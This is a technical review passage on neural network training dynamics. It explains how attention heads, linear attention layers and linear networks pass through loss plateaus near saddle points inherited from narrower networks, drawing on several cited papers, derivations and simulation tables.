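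In each head, they measured the stable rank of the change in the query-key and value-output products from their initial values. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so very weak directions add little to it. For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has stable rank 2, while one with singular values 1 and 0.1 has stable rank 1.01.

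The stable rank of the change rose gradually during training but stayed small. In the CIFAR-10 model, it stayed below 10, although the change in each product could have had a rank of up to 256. The gradual increase was clearer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the stable rank grew less.

They also multiplied the starting weights of the CIFAR-10 model by different factors, except in the layer that converts image patches into vectors. With smaller starting weights, the final changes had lower stable rank and the directions appeared more distinctly one after another. This pattern appeared to some extent at every scale they tried.

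These results are about rank, and a gradual rise in rank doesn't imply that the loss falls in stages. For example, a one-layer linear model can learn to copy two independent inputs with variances 10 and 1. If its weights start at zero, they follow 1 − e^(−10t) and 1 − e^(−t). The stable rank of the change in weights rises from about 1.01 to 2, yet the loss falls quickly from the start. The model has no saddles, and the rank rises gradually because the model learns the stronger input faster.

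The experiments also measure the change in the weights during training, whereas the theorem is about the weights themselves. The two are nearly the same when the initial weights are almost zero, but not when the initial weights are at the usual scale. Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite earlier work in which the trained weights of transformers did not have low rank. Their experiments show that training changes attention in a few directions at first and in more later. They didn't match the appearance of new directions to plateaus and drops in the loss.

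### Proofs with full attention matrices

*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer that sorts sequences into two classes, without the diagonal restriction. All its matrices, including the feedforward ones, start with random entries of size ε. At first, attention is almost uniform, and the output is roughly the average token vector multiplied by three small matrices: the value matrix and the two feedforward matrices.

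With three small factors, the length of the plateau at the origin grows like 1/ε, as in a three-layer linear network. In the diagonal model, the plateau lasts only for a time of order ln(1/ε) because the feedforward layers are fixed, leaving two small factors. The plateau's length therefore depends more on how many layers start small than on whether the matrices are diagonal.

Chen and Luo proved that, from almost every random start, the weights move away from the origin under the simplified equations that hold near it. If the weights also meet a further condition, the value matrix condenses, meaning its columns line up with a single direction set by the data. They didn't prove that training reaches this condition, but in their experiment nearly all the weights satisfied it within 200 steps.

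The query and key matrices hardly move during this time, because they affect the loss only when multiplied by the three other small matrices. For the next stage, Chen and Luo assume that the other weights have almost stopped moving while the queries and keys are still small. The query and key matrices W_Q and W_K then obey

dW_Q/dt = F W_K, dW_K/dt = Fᵀ W_Q,

where F is a nearly constant matrix that depends on the data and the other weights. This is the matrix version of the u and v equations. If F has a unique largest singular value, the corresponding direction outgrows the others and both matrices approach rank one. Chen and Luo call this rank collapse. It is compatible with gradual rank increase, since they measure the whole matrix, whose many random directions give way to one, while Boix-Adserà and colleagues measure the change, which starts with few directions and gains more.

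In Chen and Luo's experiments, this sequence did coincide with a plateau. They trained a one-layer model on artificial data with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The loss first fell quickly while the queries and keys barely changed, then levelled off, and during the plateau the rank of the query and key matrices fell sharply. A two-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, without the usual layer normalisation, showed the same order of events. Chen and Luo cite the flat loss and the nearly constant directions of the other weights as evidence that those weights had reached a near-fixed point. The flat loss is weak evidence for this, since it is what the saddle is supposed to explain.

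*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identified such a fixed point in a simpler model with one attention head and no feedforward layer. In its data, the next token either repeats the current one or is drawn at random from a distribution in which one token is more common than the others. When training starts from small weights, the model first leaves the origin as the embedding and output matrices grow together. The paper proves that there is another fixed point, where the network predicts the overall token frequencies and ignores the current token. The embedding and output weights have no unstable direction there, but the queries and keys have exactly one. Escaping along it takes time of order ln(1/ε) and concentrates attention on the most common token.

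The proof assumes that training comes close to this fixed point, and the evidence for this is experimental. Later in training, the concentration on the common token weakens. If the rarer tokens are all equally frequent, there is then a degenerate fixed point where curvature provides no escape direction. In a three-token example, a small difference δ between the rarer tokens' frequencies creates an escape direction with a growth rate proportional to δ. The length of the plateau near this degenerate point would depend on the data as well as on ε.

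*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* reports experiments on layers with several heads. All the heads first learned the most important attention pattern together, then one head moved to the next pattern while the others adjusted to compensate. The paper's proofs treat each phase separately, using a simplified model in which attention depends only on position. They assume that the heads start out nearly identical, with almost uniform attention. The more alike the heads are at the start, the longer they move together.

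### The four checks on attention weights

The single diagonal head provides good evidence of fixed points on the plateaus, because the theory specifies these points and the weights returned to their plateau values after being disturbed. Chen and colleagues also state which function their model should compute on the plateau, which makes the claim easy to test. Boix-Adserà and colleagues identified no fixed point for the vision transformers or GPT-2, and these models start far from the origin.

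The race algorithm predicts which coordinate will activate next and when. The published test compares runs at different ε with each other, but doesn't compare the measured activation times with times calculated from the gradients. Chen and colleagues tested the direction of an escape. In a run with four tokens, every position type's attention to the most common token rose between steps 350 and 550, as their analysis predicts.

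The strongest result for the diagonal head is that its plateaus lengthened in proportion to ln(1/ε) as the starting scale ε shrank to extremely small values. The CIFAR-10 scale experiment doesn't show whether this holds for ordinary transformers, because it measured the rank of the weight changes, not the length of the plateaus.

In the diagonal model, as in the linear one, a pair that starts at exactly zero never becomes active. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* reports a similar test with several heads and full value matrices. When all the heads started out identical, the model learned the first pattern and then stopped improving, because leaving that saddle requires the heads to differ. When the heads started with small random differences, the model learned the remaining patterns too. Boix-Adserà and colleagues did no comparable experiment on the vision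 transformers or GPT-2, so their rank measurements could reflect either saddle escapes or ordinary differences in learning speed.

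## Linear attention learning regression from examples in the prompt

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Induction heads are one circuit that does this. Regression is a simpler task to analyze. The prompt contains examples of an unknown linear rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new input. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) worked out how a single attention layer learns to do this. They removed the softmax but didn't need to assume diagonal matrices. They found that the loss drops once if the layer's key and query matrices are merged into one, and can drop many times if they are separate.

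### The task and the model

Each prompt has its own rule, a random vector w of D numbers. The prompt contains N examples, each an input xₙ with its answer yₙ = w·xₙ, followed by a query input x_q. The model has to output w·x_q. The inputs come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ, which is the same for all prompts. Memorising one rule doesn't help, because w is drawn anew for each prompt with mean zero.

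Each example is one token that holds both xₙ and yₙ. Without the softmax, each head uses the raw attention scores, here divided by N. Suppose a head has a key vector k, a query vector q and a value weight v. It gives example n the score (k·xₙ)(q·x_q), multiplies that by v yₙ and averages over the examples. The result is

v (β·k)(q·x_q), where β = (y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N)/N.

The head uses the examples only through the vector β. In a long prompt, β is close to Λw, so the correct answer is close to β·(Λ⁻¹x_q). The layer computes β·(Mx_q), where the matrix M is the sum of the heads' contributions, so training has to bring M close to Λ⁻¹. The remaining entries of the weight matrices start at zero, and Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow keeps them there on this task.

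### Merged matrices and a single drop

Many theoretical papers replace the product of the key and query matrices with one matrix U. Each head then contributes vU to M. The output is a weighted sum of the D² products between an entry of β and an entry of x_q, so the layer is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with those products as inputs and one output. Because there is only one output, there is only one direction of growth at the origin, as in the earlier example with the target 2x₁ + x₂.

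At a fixed point of gradient flow, this network can compute only two functions, the zero function and the one given by the best possible M. Let G be the matrix that gives, for each entry of M, the rate at which half the mean squared error falls as that entry increases. Gradient flow changes each head's U at the rate vG. If any head has a nonzero v, its U stops changing only when G is zero, which means M is already the best possible matrix. If every v is zero, the layer outputs zero.

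When all the inputs have variance one and are uncorrelated, the layer's output is σ(t) β·x_q. For long prompts and small starting weights, the formula that Zhang and colleagues derived becomes

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + (√D/ε² − 1) e^(−2√D t)),

where ε is the norm of each layer's starting weights. This is the S-curve for one mode of a linear network with s = √D, rescaled to end at one. With D = 4 and ε = 0.01, σ reaches one half after about 2.5 units of time. In shorter prompts, β is a noisy estimate, so σ levels off below one. With 31 examples it stops at 0.86.

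For other covariance matrices, there is no formula for the whole curve, but the plateau lasts about ln(1/ε)/‖Λ²‖, where ‖Λ²‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Λ².

### Separate matrices and partial solutions

In a standard transformer the key and query matrices are separate, and each has lower rank than the space it reads from. In the simplest case the rank is one, so each head has one key vector and one query vector, as in the formula for a single head above. Its weights obey

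dv/dt = k·(Gq), dk/dt = vGq, dq/dt = vGᵀk.

The matrix G now always appears multiplied by k or q. A head therefore stops changing when the products of G with its own k and q are zero, even if G itself is far from zero.

The principal directions of the inputs are the eigenvectors of Λ, and the eigenvalue λ of each one is the variance of the inputs along it. If a head has k and q along the first principal direction and has fitted that direction as well as possible, G has no component left along it, so the head receives no gradient, however poorly the layer fits the other directions. A head whose v, k and q are all zero also receives no gradient. A layer made up of these two kinds of heads is therefore at a fixed point with a partial solution.

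Zhang and colleagues prove that there is such a fixed point for every subset of the D principal directions, so there are 2^D in total, or 16 with four directions. These fixed points include the two functions from the merged case, which correspond to no directions and to all of them.

The two models also differ in effective width, the number of heads a solution needs. One merged head can hold the entire matrix M, so the full solution needs only one head. A rank-one head can hold only one direction, so the full solution needs D heads, and there are simpler solutions that need one, two or three. The general account by Zhang and colleagues extends this idea to many architectures.

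### What the layer computes on each plateau

From small random weights, the layer visits only D + 1 of the 2^D fixed points. It learns the principal direction with the largest variance first, then the second largest, and so on. After learning m of them, with long prompts, it outputs

w·(the part of x_q that lies in the first m principal directions).

Statisticians call this principal component regression. It finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, then fits the answers using only those directions. The layer learns the principal directions and their variances during training and stores them in its weights, which are the same for every prompt. It then gets the rule from the examples in the current prompt. Once the layer has learned all D directions, principal component regression becomes ordinary least squares, the same solution that the merged layer reaches in one drop of the loss.

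If training stopped on an intermediate plateau, the model would therefore learn from its prompt but ignore part of the query. For example, if the inputs have two directions and the layer has learned only the first, it answers correctly for queries along the first direction and outputs zero for queries along the second. In-context learning improves in several abrupt steps here rather than appearing all at once.

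With long prompts, learning a direction of variance λ lowers the mean squared error by λ. For shorter prompts the drop is smaller, namely

λ / (1 + (1 + T/λ)/N),

where T is the sum of all the variances. This gives the height of every plateau before training starts.

### The order and length of the plateaus

On the first plateau, G is close to Λ² because the variance along each direction enters twice, once through β and once through the query. Along a principal direction with variance λ, the component of k therefore grows at a rate of vλ² times the component of q, and the component of q grows at vλ² times the component of k. Both vectors line up with the direction of largest variance. Once one head has learned that direction, the direction disappears from G, and the remaining small heads start to align with the one that has the next largest variance.

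To describe the timing, Zhang and colleagues assume that the growing head is already aligned with its direction, that its v, k and q have equal norms, and that the other heads hold still. This is an approximation suggested by their equations and simulations, not something they prove. It leaves one equation for the whole layer. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, use its form on the plateau,

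dv/dt = λ²v².

The wait is the integral of dv/(λ²v²) from the starting value of v to its value at the end of the plateau. If v starts at ε, the wait is about 1/(λ²ε). Each head multiplies three small quantities, so the wait grows as 1/ε, as in a three-layer linear network with small initial weights.

The head that learns a later direction has been changing since training began, so its size when its plateau starts depends on the random starting weights and on all the training before that point. The later drops therefore vary more in timing from run to run.

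### Two input directions

Suppose the inputs have variance 2 along one direction and 1 along the other, and the prompts are very long. The mean squared error starts at 3, falls to 1 when the layer has learned only the first direction, and reaches 0 when it has learned both.

Let the separate layer have two heads, one aligned with each direction, with v and the norms of k and q all starting at 0.01. The heads then never interact, and each follows

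dv/dt = λ²v²(1 − λv³).

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a related simplification, starting the query and key matrices as small multiples of the identity, so that training only rescales fixed directions. For comparison, let both layers of the merged model's equivalent network start with norm 0.01, already aligned with the first direction of growth. Integrating the equations gives these losses:

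| Time | Merged | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 24 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 98 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The separate layer has learned half of the first direction by time 24.7 and half of the second by 99.1. The formula 1/(λ²ε) predicts times of 25 and 100. Between the drops, the loss stays at 1.0 for about 70 units of time.

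The merged layer also fits the stronger direction first. But by the time it has nearly fit that direction, it has already learned about a quarter of the weaker one, and its value weights are no longer small. It then learns the rest of the weaker direction at an ordinary pace, without a pause.

If ε is ten times smaller, the merged layer's drop comes only about 0.6 units later, while the separate layer's two drops move to roughly 250 and 1,000.

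### How the rank of a head changes the number of plateaus

Attention heads in practical transformers have a rank R above one, so each has several pairs of key and query vectors. All the pairs in a head share one value weight, v. The first pair and v must both grow from small values, which takes time of order 1/ε. When the next pair in the same head grows, v is already large and only the key and query are still small, so the pair grows exponentially and takes time of order ln(1/ε).

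Long plateaus should therefore occur only when training has to start a new head, which happens after every R directions. Zhang and colleagues tested this with eight input directions, 31 examples per prompt and nine heads, giving the directions variances proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. They saw eight plateaus with rank one, four clear ones with rank two, and two with rank four. The other fixed points still existed, but training paused at them briefly or not at all.

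Separating the matrices thus creates the intermediate saddles, but they may not show up in the loss curve. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) found that merged and separate weights had similar training dynamics in another linear attention model when there were fewer training prompts than D².

The merged layer and the separate layer with at least D rank-one heads can compute the same functions and end at the same solution. But the number of drops depends on how the weights are arranged, as with the diagonal linear network. This limits what we can learn about real transformers from theory based on merged matrices. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) acknowledges that merging the matrices can change the course of training markedly, but still merges them for its analysis.

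### Simulations, and softmax restored

The main simulations used four input directions and 31 examples per prompt. The loss of a merged layer with eight heads dropped once, and its curve matched that of the equivalent two-layer network. For a separate layer with four rank-one heads, Zhang and colleagues set the variances along the four input directions to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their formula gives plateaus at losses of 1.00, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of 0.14. Six runs from different random starts had plateaus at these losses. In the run whose weights they examined, a new head aligned with the next principal direction at each drop, and the value weights closely followed the single equation.

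The same patterns appeared with 32 and 64 input directions and 127 examples, though with more noise. They also appeared when the model had to predict every answer in the prompt instead of only the last one, which changes the theory only through the average of 1/N.

When directions had equal variances, the model learned them in no fixed order, but plateaus sometimes remained. With variances of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, rank-one heads could still learn two equally strong directions at different times because one head happened to start larger than another. In some runs, the plateau did not appear.

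Zhang and colleagues then restored the softmax and kept everything else the same. The merged layer still had one abrupt drop in loss, and the separate rank-one layer still had several, with much slower training between drops. This suggests that the arrangement of the weights matters in softmax attention too. It doesn't show that the slow phases are at the same fixed points, because the derivation of those points relies on linear attention. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies softmax heads on this task directly.

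The theory also depends on every prompt having a new rule. When some training prompts shared one fixed rule, the merged linear layer partly memorised it. The entries that had stayed at zero could then grow, and the description in terms of β alone no longer held.

### Checking the plateaus

Linear attention with separate matrices does well on the first check. Zhang and colleagues identify the function the layer computes at each fixed point. On the intermediate plateaus as well as the one at the origin, the loss and the structure of the weights match those at the fixed points.

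For the second check, the theory predicts which direction the next head will learn and how far the loss will fall, and the simulations match both predictions. The variances alone can't explain the plateaus, because the merged layer gets the same inputs and learns the directions without plateaus between them.

The evidence on starting scale is less exact. Zhang and colleagues didn't fit the measured plateau lengths to either the logarithm or the power law, but larger starting weights shortened every plateau, and the largest removed them, leaving a smooth exponential decline. They varied ε from 0.1 down to 10⁻⁶ in the merged layer but only from 0.8 to 0.02 in the separate one. If the 1/ε law holds, lowering ε from 0.02 to 10⁻⁶ would make the first plateau 20,000 times longer.

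Changing the rank of the heads is a good intervention because it speeds up particular escapes without changing the set of functions at the fixed points. It shortened the plateaus that the theory predicted it would shorten. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) changed the optimiser to a simplified version of Muon, which rescales each update to a weight matrix so that it is equally strong in every direction it contains. With two input directions, gradient flow learned one head at a time, while simplified Muon learned all the heads together and avoided the intermediate saddles. If the second head in the two-direction example starts at exactly zero, it never grows, as in the linear and diagonal models, and the loss stays at 1.

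## A general account and the conditions it needs

Linear networks, diagonal attention heads and linear attention all pause at points where they use only part of their capacity. Zhang, Saxe and Latham, who also worked on the linear attention results, presented a common explanation at ICLR in 2026. They show that a wide network also has the fixed points of every narrower version of itself, and that these points are connected by paths that gradient flow cannot leave. They argue that small starting weights keep training close to these paths, so the network starts using new units one or a few at a time.

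### Fixed points inherited from narrower networks

The account applies to any layer that sums the contributions of many units of the same kind. For an input z, unit i contributes φ(z; uᵢ)vᵢ, where uᵢ holds the weights inside the unit and vᵢ holds the weights that pass its result on. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. For a head, u holds the key and query matrices, and v holds the product of the value and output matrices. Other layers can come before and after this one.

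Suppose a network is at a fixed point and we add a unit to the layer. There are four ways to choose the weights so that the network computes the same function as before and every gradient is still zero:

- Duplicate a unit. The copy has the same u as the original, and the two divide the original v between them, with γv for one and (1 − γ)v for the other. This works for every kind of unit.
- Add a silent unit, with v = 0 and a u for which the unit outputs zero on every input. This works for tanh neurons, but not for sigmoid neurons, whose output is never zero.
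- Add a unit whose u and v are multiples of an existing unit's, and reduce the existing v to compensate. This works if multiplying u by a number multiplies the unit's output by the same number. ReLU neurons have this property for positive numbers.
- Add a unit whose weights combine those of several existing units. This works if the unit's output is linear in u, as in a linear network.

The gradients stay at zero. The network computes the same function, so it makes the same errors. The gradient for v depends on those errors and the unit's output, and the gradient for u depends on the errors and v. A duplicate's gradients are therefore equal or proportional to the original's, which were zero. In a silent unit, the output and v are both zero, so both gradients are zero.

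Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari discovered the duplicated and silent constructions in 2000, for two-layer fully connected networks. Zhang and colleagues added the proportional and linearly dependent constructions and extended the result to convolutional and attention layers. These additions matter because training in their examples visited saddles with silent, proportional or linearly dependent units, but never ones that needed the duplicated construction.

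Repeating these steps shows that the best solution for a narrow network remains a fixed point in every wider one, even if its loss is high. In the wider network, this point could be a saddle or a local minimum. It is always a saddle in linear networks if the loss can still fall, and it is a saddle in other architectures under mild conditions. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Maleknia and Sato, 2026) also cites a 2021 result by Şimşek and colleagues that duplicating neurons in a narrow network at a strict saddle leaves the wider network at a strict saddle too, provided the narrow network had no redundant neurons.

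Whether a softmax head can output zero for every input depends on how its weights are parameterized. Setting the keys and queries to zero makes attention uniform, so the head still outputs an average of its inputs. If a single matrix replaces the value and output matrices, no choice of keys and queries makes the output zero for every input. With separate value and output matrices, as in a standard transformer, setting both to zero makes the head's output and gradients zero.

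### Paths between saddles

If two units have exactly the same weights, they receive the same gradients and stay identical throughout training. Similarly, a silent unit stays silent, proportional ReLU neurons stay proportional, and linearly dependent units in a linear network stay dependent. Each of these relations defines an invariant manifold on which the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. For example, one unit with twice the v could replace two identical ones. Each additional relation lowers the effective width by one.

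These manifolds connect the saddles. Suppose a network is at a saddle with effective width one, and a small change to its weights breaks exactly one of the relations. Its effective width is now two, and gradient flow can't raise it further. If the weights settle, they reach a fixed point with an effective width of at most two, which is usually another saddle of the full network. Breaking one more relation there starts the next stage.

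Random weights almost never lie exactly on an invariant manifold, so the theory has to work near one. In *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) trained a two-neuron network to imitate a single neuron, starting with the two neurons almost identical. When the neurons differed by 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵ at the start, they stayed close together for much of training. With a difference of 10⁻⁵, the network also generalised well from four examples, although it had six weights. Zhao and colleagues attribute this generalisation to the two neurons acting as one, which left only about three weights free to vary.

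Weights that start on a manifold of identical neurons also stay on it under ordinary gradient descent with random data. In a network with 100 hidden neurons, Zhao and colleagues started two neurons with the same weights and drew a new random example at each of 2,000 steps. The distance between the two neurons stayed below 10⁻⁵⁰ with all three loss functions they tried. Some manifolds in ReLU and linear networks are curved, and finite steps can move the weights off those.

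### Separation between directions

Learning proceeds in stages only if one part of the network grows far ahead of the rest. In linear networks, the data cause this uneven growth.

Let C be the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs. Near the origin, every hidden unit approximately follows

dv/dt = Cu, du/dt = Cᵀv.

In every unit, the component along a mode with singular value s grows like e^(st). Zhang and colleagues prove that under these equations, when the weights along the strongest mode have reached ordinary size, the rest are still of size

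ε^(1 − s₂/s₁),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values.

With singular values of 2 and 1 and a starting scale of 0.001, this gives about 0.03. With singular values of 2 and 1.9, it gives about 0.7, and the starting scale would have to be about 10⁻³⁰ to bring that down to 0.03.

All the hidden units grow along the same mode, so their weights become nearly proportional to each other. The network then has an effective width of about one, even though many units are active. The weight matrices have low rank, and the learned feature is spread across the whole layer.

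### Separation between units

On a plateau, a linear attention head grows approximately as dv/dt = v², leaving out the factor that depends on the data. The solution is

v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t),

where v₀ is the starting value. Suppose one head starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005.

| Time | Starts at 0.01 | Starts at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0050 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.0067 |
| 90 | 0.100 | 0.0091 |
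| 99 | 1.000 | 0.0099 |

When the first head reaches 1, the second is still at about 0.01 and would need another 100 units of time to reach 1. If both heads grew exponentially at the same rate, the second would stay half the size of the first and reach 0.5 when the first reached 1. Under dv/dt = v², a head's relative growth rate is v itself, so the ratio between a slightly larger head and a smaller one keeps increasing.

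The two heads in this example follow the same equation and differ only in their random starting sizes, so nothing in the data favours one over the other. In the full model, the data still determine which direction a head learns and how fast, but heads can separate even if every direction in the data is equally strong.

Zhang and colleagues carry out a similar calculation for two-layer networks in which each unit is quadratic in u. They reduce the equations for each unit to a single equation. The time a unit takes to become large is proportional to 1/ε, and so are the differences in this time between units, so the other units are still of order ε when the first one becomes large. They assume that the matrix playing the role of C has both positive and negative eigenvalues. Linear attention meets this condition because a head's key and query enter only through their product, so the eigenvalues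 come in pairs of opposite sign.

On a plateau, such a network has sparse weights, which are large in a few units and close to zero in many others. Each feature belongs to a particular unit, whereas a linear network spreads each feature over all its units.

### Testing the two mechanisms

The two mechanisms imply different predictions about what shortens a plateau. Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations with three directions to learn, whose strengths were proportional to 1, 2^(−κ) and 3^(−κ), so all three were equally strong at κ = 0.

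| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More hidden units or heads | little effect | shorter plateaus |
| More similar strengths | shorter plateaus | shorter plateaus |
| Equal strengths | only the initial plateau remains | later plateaus remain, but shorter |

Adding heads shortens plateaus because the random starting sizes lie closer together. In the dv/dt = v² example, suppose the second head starts at 0.0099 instead of 0.005. It is then at 0.50 when the first head reaches 1, and reaches 1 only one unit of time later. Zhang and colleagues used 10 network units to illustrate linear attention and quadratic networks, instead of the 50 they used elsewhere, because a larger number made the plateaus very short. A layer with many heads could therefore learn smoothly even when its weights start small.

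Adding hidden units to a linear network doesn't have this effect, because each unit has a component along every mode and the modes grow at rates set by the data. The layer only needs enough units to represent all the modes.

The results for equal strengths explain why plateaus sometimes remained in the earlier linear attention study when several input directions had the same variance. They also count against the idea that plateaus occur only because some parts of the data are harder to learn than others. If so, making the directions equally strong should have removed the later plateaus from both architectures.

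The theory also explains why linear networks that start from large low-rank weights can still go through plateaus. Such weights are far from any saddle but near an invariant manifold. In the linear network with singular values 2 and 1, suppose both weights of the s = 2 mode start at 2 and both weights of the s = 1 mode start at 0.001. The initial gradient has length 5.7, so training starts far from any fixed point. The loss falls from 2.5 to 0.51 in half a unit of time, then stays near 0.5 until the weaker mode grows at around time 7. If all four weights start at 2, the loss falls from 6.5 to 0.01 in one unit of time, with no plateau.

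Zhang and colleagues saw both patterns in their simulations. The plateaus disappeared when the initial weights already had the effective width that the task required. Later plateaus therefore depend on how close the initial weights are to a manifold of low effective width, and small weights are only one way to be close.

The theory also worked reasonably well on real images. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell apart pairs of MNIST digits, using random batches and starting weights of about 10⁻⁶. The loss dropped twice, and each time another singular value of the first-layer weight matrix grew. The third largest stayed near zero.

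For the linear network, they calculated the growth rates along the unstable directions at the two saddles:

| Digits | Growth rate at the first saddle | Growth rate at the second saddle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 4.20 | 3.90 |
| 0 and 8 | 5.21 | 5.21 |
| 5 and 7 | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| 3 and 5 | 4.62 | 1.38 |

These rates roughly matched the lengths of the plateaus. The second plateau was longer for the digits 3 and 5, which look alike, than for 0 and 1. This is a good result on the second check because the rates come from the data and the saddle rather than from the measured loss curve.

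The evidence on the third check is weaker. The plateaus gradually shortened as the random starting weights got larger. With intermediate starting weights, the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex functions, but they didn't come as close to the saddles. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the plateau lengths with a formula in ε.

### What they proved

The parts of the account have different levels of support.

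| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Wide networks inherit the fixed points of narrower ones | Theorem for layers of the form above, at any depth, including softmax attention |
| Relations such as equal weights persist during training | Theorem with the same scope, under gradient flow |
| One direction outgrows the others | Theorem about the approximate equations for two-layer linear networks near the origin |
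| One unit outgrows the others | Derivation from the approximate equations for two-layer quadratic networks near the origin |
| Training reaches the next saddle and repeats the process | Heuristic argument and simulations |
| Deep networks follow the same two mechanisms | Conjecture and simulations |

The largest gap in the account is how the weights get from one saddle to the next. Growth near a saddle brings the weights close to an invariant manifold, but they must stay close long enough to reach the next fixed point on it. Zhang and colleagues don't know how close they must stay. They note that proofs of the whole sequence existed only for diagonal linear networks in the limit of small starting weights. A later calculation by Martin and colleagues covers two-layer linear networks with one kind of random start.

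We also can't generally predict from the account which saddle comes next. A linear network with four modes has six fixed-point functions of effective width two, one for each pair of modes. With whitened inputs and typical small weights, it learns the two strongest modes, but with correlated inputs the pair is harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the current saddle alone determines the next one. In the diagonal attention model it doesn't, because which weights become active next depends on how much the inactive weights grew during earlier plateaus.

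Zhang and colleagues conjecture that in deep networks, the type of separation in a layer depends on how a unit's output φ varies with its own weights u. If φ is linear in u, directions should separate, and if it is quadratic, units should separate. Weights in earlier layers that all the units share don't count. For example, each unit in the second hidden layer of a three-layer linear network is linear in its own weights, so the layer should gain one direction at a time.

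In simulations of several deeper networks, including three-layer linear and ReLU networks and a linear attention layer followed by two linear layers, the first layer of each had an effective width of one on the intermediate plateau and two at the end. But the theory doesn't predict which layers of a deep network will gain units at each drop in the loss. This is a particular problem for transformers, where attention and feedforward layers could both grow.

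Transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer networks in which a connection skipped zero, one or two layers. All learned in stages, but they learned faster when the connection skipped more layers. The weights in a skipped layer can stay near zero while the signal goes around it, so a four-layer network that skips two layers initially learns like a two-layer one. In a linear network, the first wait should then grow as ln(1/ε) rather than 1/ε² as the starting scale ε shrinks. Depth alone therefore doesn't imply extreme delays in a transformer.

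The theorems about fixed points and manifolds apply to softmax attention heads, but the analysis of growth doesn't. A softmax head with zero keys and queries averages over positions, so v can start learning from that average before the head learns where to attend. Linear attention has no such average. Zhang and colleagues simulated a small softmax layer and saw an abrupt drop in the loss, but they have no theory of what such a layer learns first.

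Chen and Luo's softmax equations suggest that the mechanism could change during training. In the later stage they describe, the queries and keys grow like the two layers of a linear network, so directions would separate because of the data. Results on how several softmax heads specialise are a separate matter because they also depend on the task.

### When the conditions fail

Training goes from saddle to saddle only if two conditions hold. The starting weights must be close to an invariant manifold with fewer effective units than the task needs. When the weights leave each saddle, they must also be close to a manifold with only one or a few more effective units. Networks can fail to meet either condition, and a loss curve doesn't always reveal the failure.

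Tanh networks can start near the right manifold and still leave it. While the weights are small, they grow as in a linear network, and all the neurons line up in the same direction. Aligned neurons of different lengths are equivalent to one neuron in a linear network and remain so, but this isn't true in a tanh network, because tanh(x) and tanh(2x) have different shapes and no single tanh neuron can compute their sum. As the weights grow, the neurons receive different gradients and the alignment breaks down.

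Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably don't go from saddle to saddle in general. Their theory makes no prediction for these networks after the first abrupt drop. This is compatible with Rawal and DeWeese's theorem, which covers only the first escape.

Nonlinearity alone doesn't cause the problem, as the activation function x·tanh(x) shows. This function is approximately x² near zero, so one neuron outgrows the others while their outputs stay close to zero. Neurons with zero output do define an invariant manifold in this network. In simulations, learning paused when the network had one large neuron and finished with two, as the theory predicts.

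Tanh networks can still have plateaus near inherited saddles, but small starting weights don't reliably lead from one saddle to the next. Fukumizu and Amari first proposed that such saddles cause plateaus in a tanh network with two hidden neurons. Maleknia and Sato trained a network of the same kind on 100 examples of the function 2 tanh(x) for two million steps. The loss levelled off as the weights approached a region where the network computes a function that a smaller network could also compute. Since one neuron is enough to fit 2 tanh(x), the experiment doesn't test whether a wide tanh network gains neurons one by one.

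Large random weights almost never lie near a manifold of low effective width, so plateaus usually disappear when the initial weights are large. If the weights are large enough, they barely change relative to their size during training, and the network learns almost like a model that is linear in its weights. It still learns some patterns faster than others, but without passing near saddles.

The loss drops only once in linear networks with a single output and in linear attention with merged key and query matrices. One hidden unit or head can do the whole task, so there are no intermediate saddles for training to pass through.

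### Must every plateau have a narrower solution?

If every fixed point came from a narrower network, a simple test for saddles in large models would be whether the network on each plateau computes something that a version with fewer neurons or heads could also compute. Zhang and colleagues haven't found fixed points or invariant manifolds outside their constructions, but they leave open whether any exist.

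Other fixed points do exist, at least for very narrow networks. In the example with singular values 2 and 1, a network with a single hidden unit can learn only one mode. The point where it has learned only the weaker mode is a saddle, because shifting toward the stronger one would lower the loss. But no narrower network can compute the same function, since the only narrower network has no hidden units and outputs zero.

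Training can pause at this saddle. If the hidden unit's weights along the weaker mode start at 0.001 and those along the stronger mode at 10⁻¹², the loss stays close to 2.0 from about time 9 to time 19. It then falls to 0.5 as the unit switches modes. If the network had two hidden units, a narrower one could compute the same function. So any theorem that all saddles come from narrower networks would have to require a minimum width.

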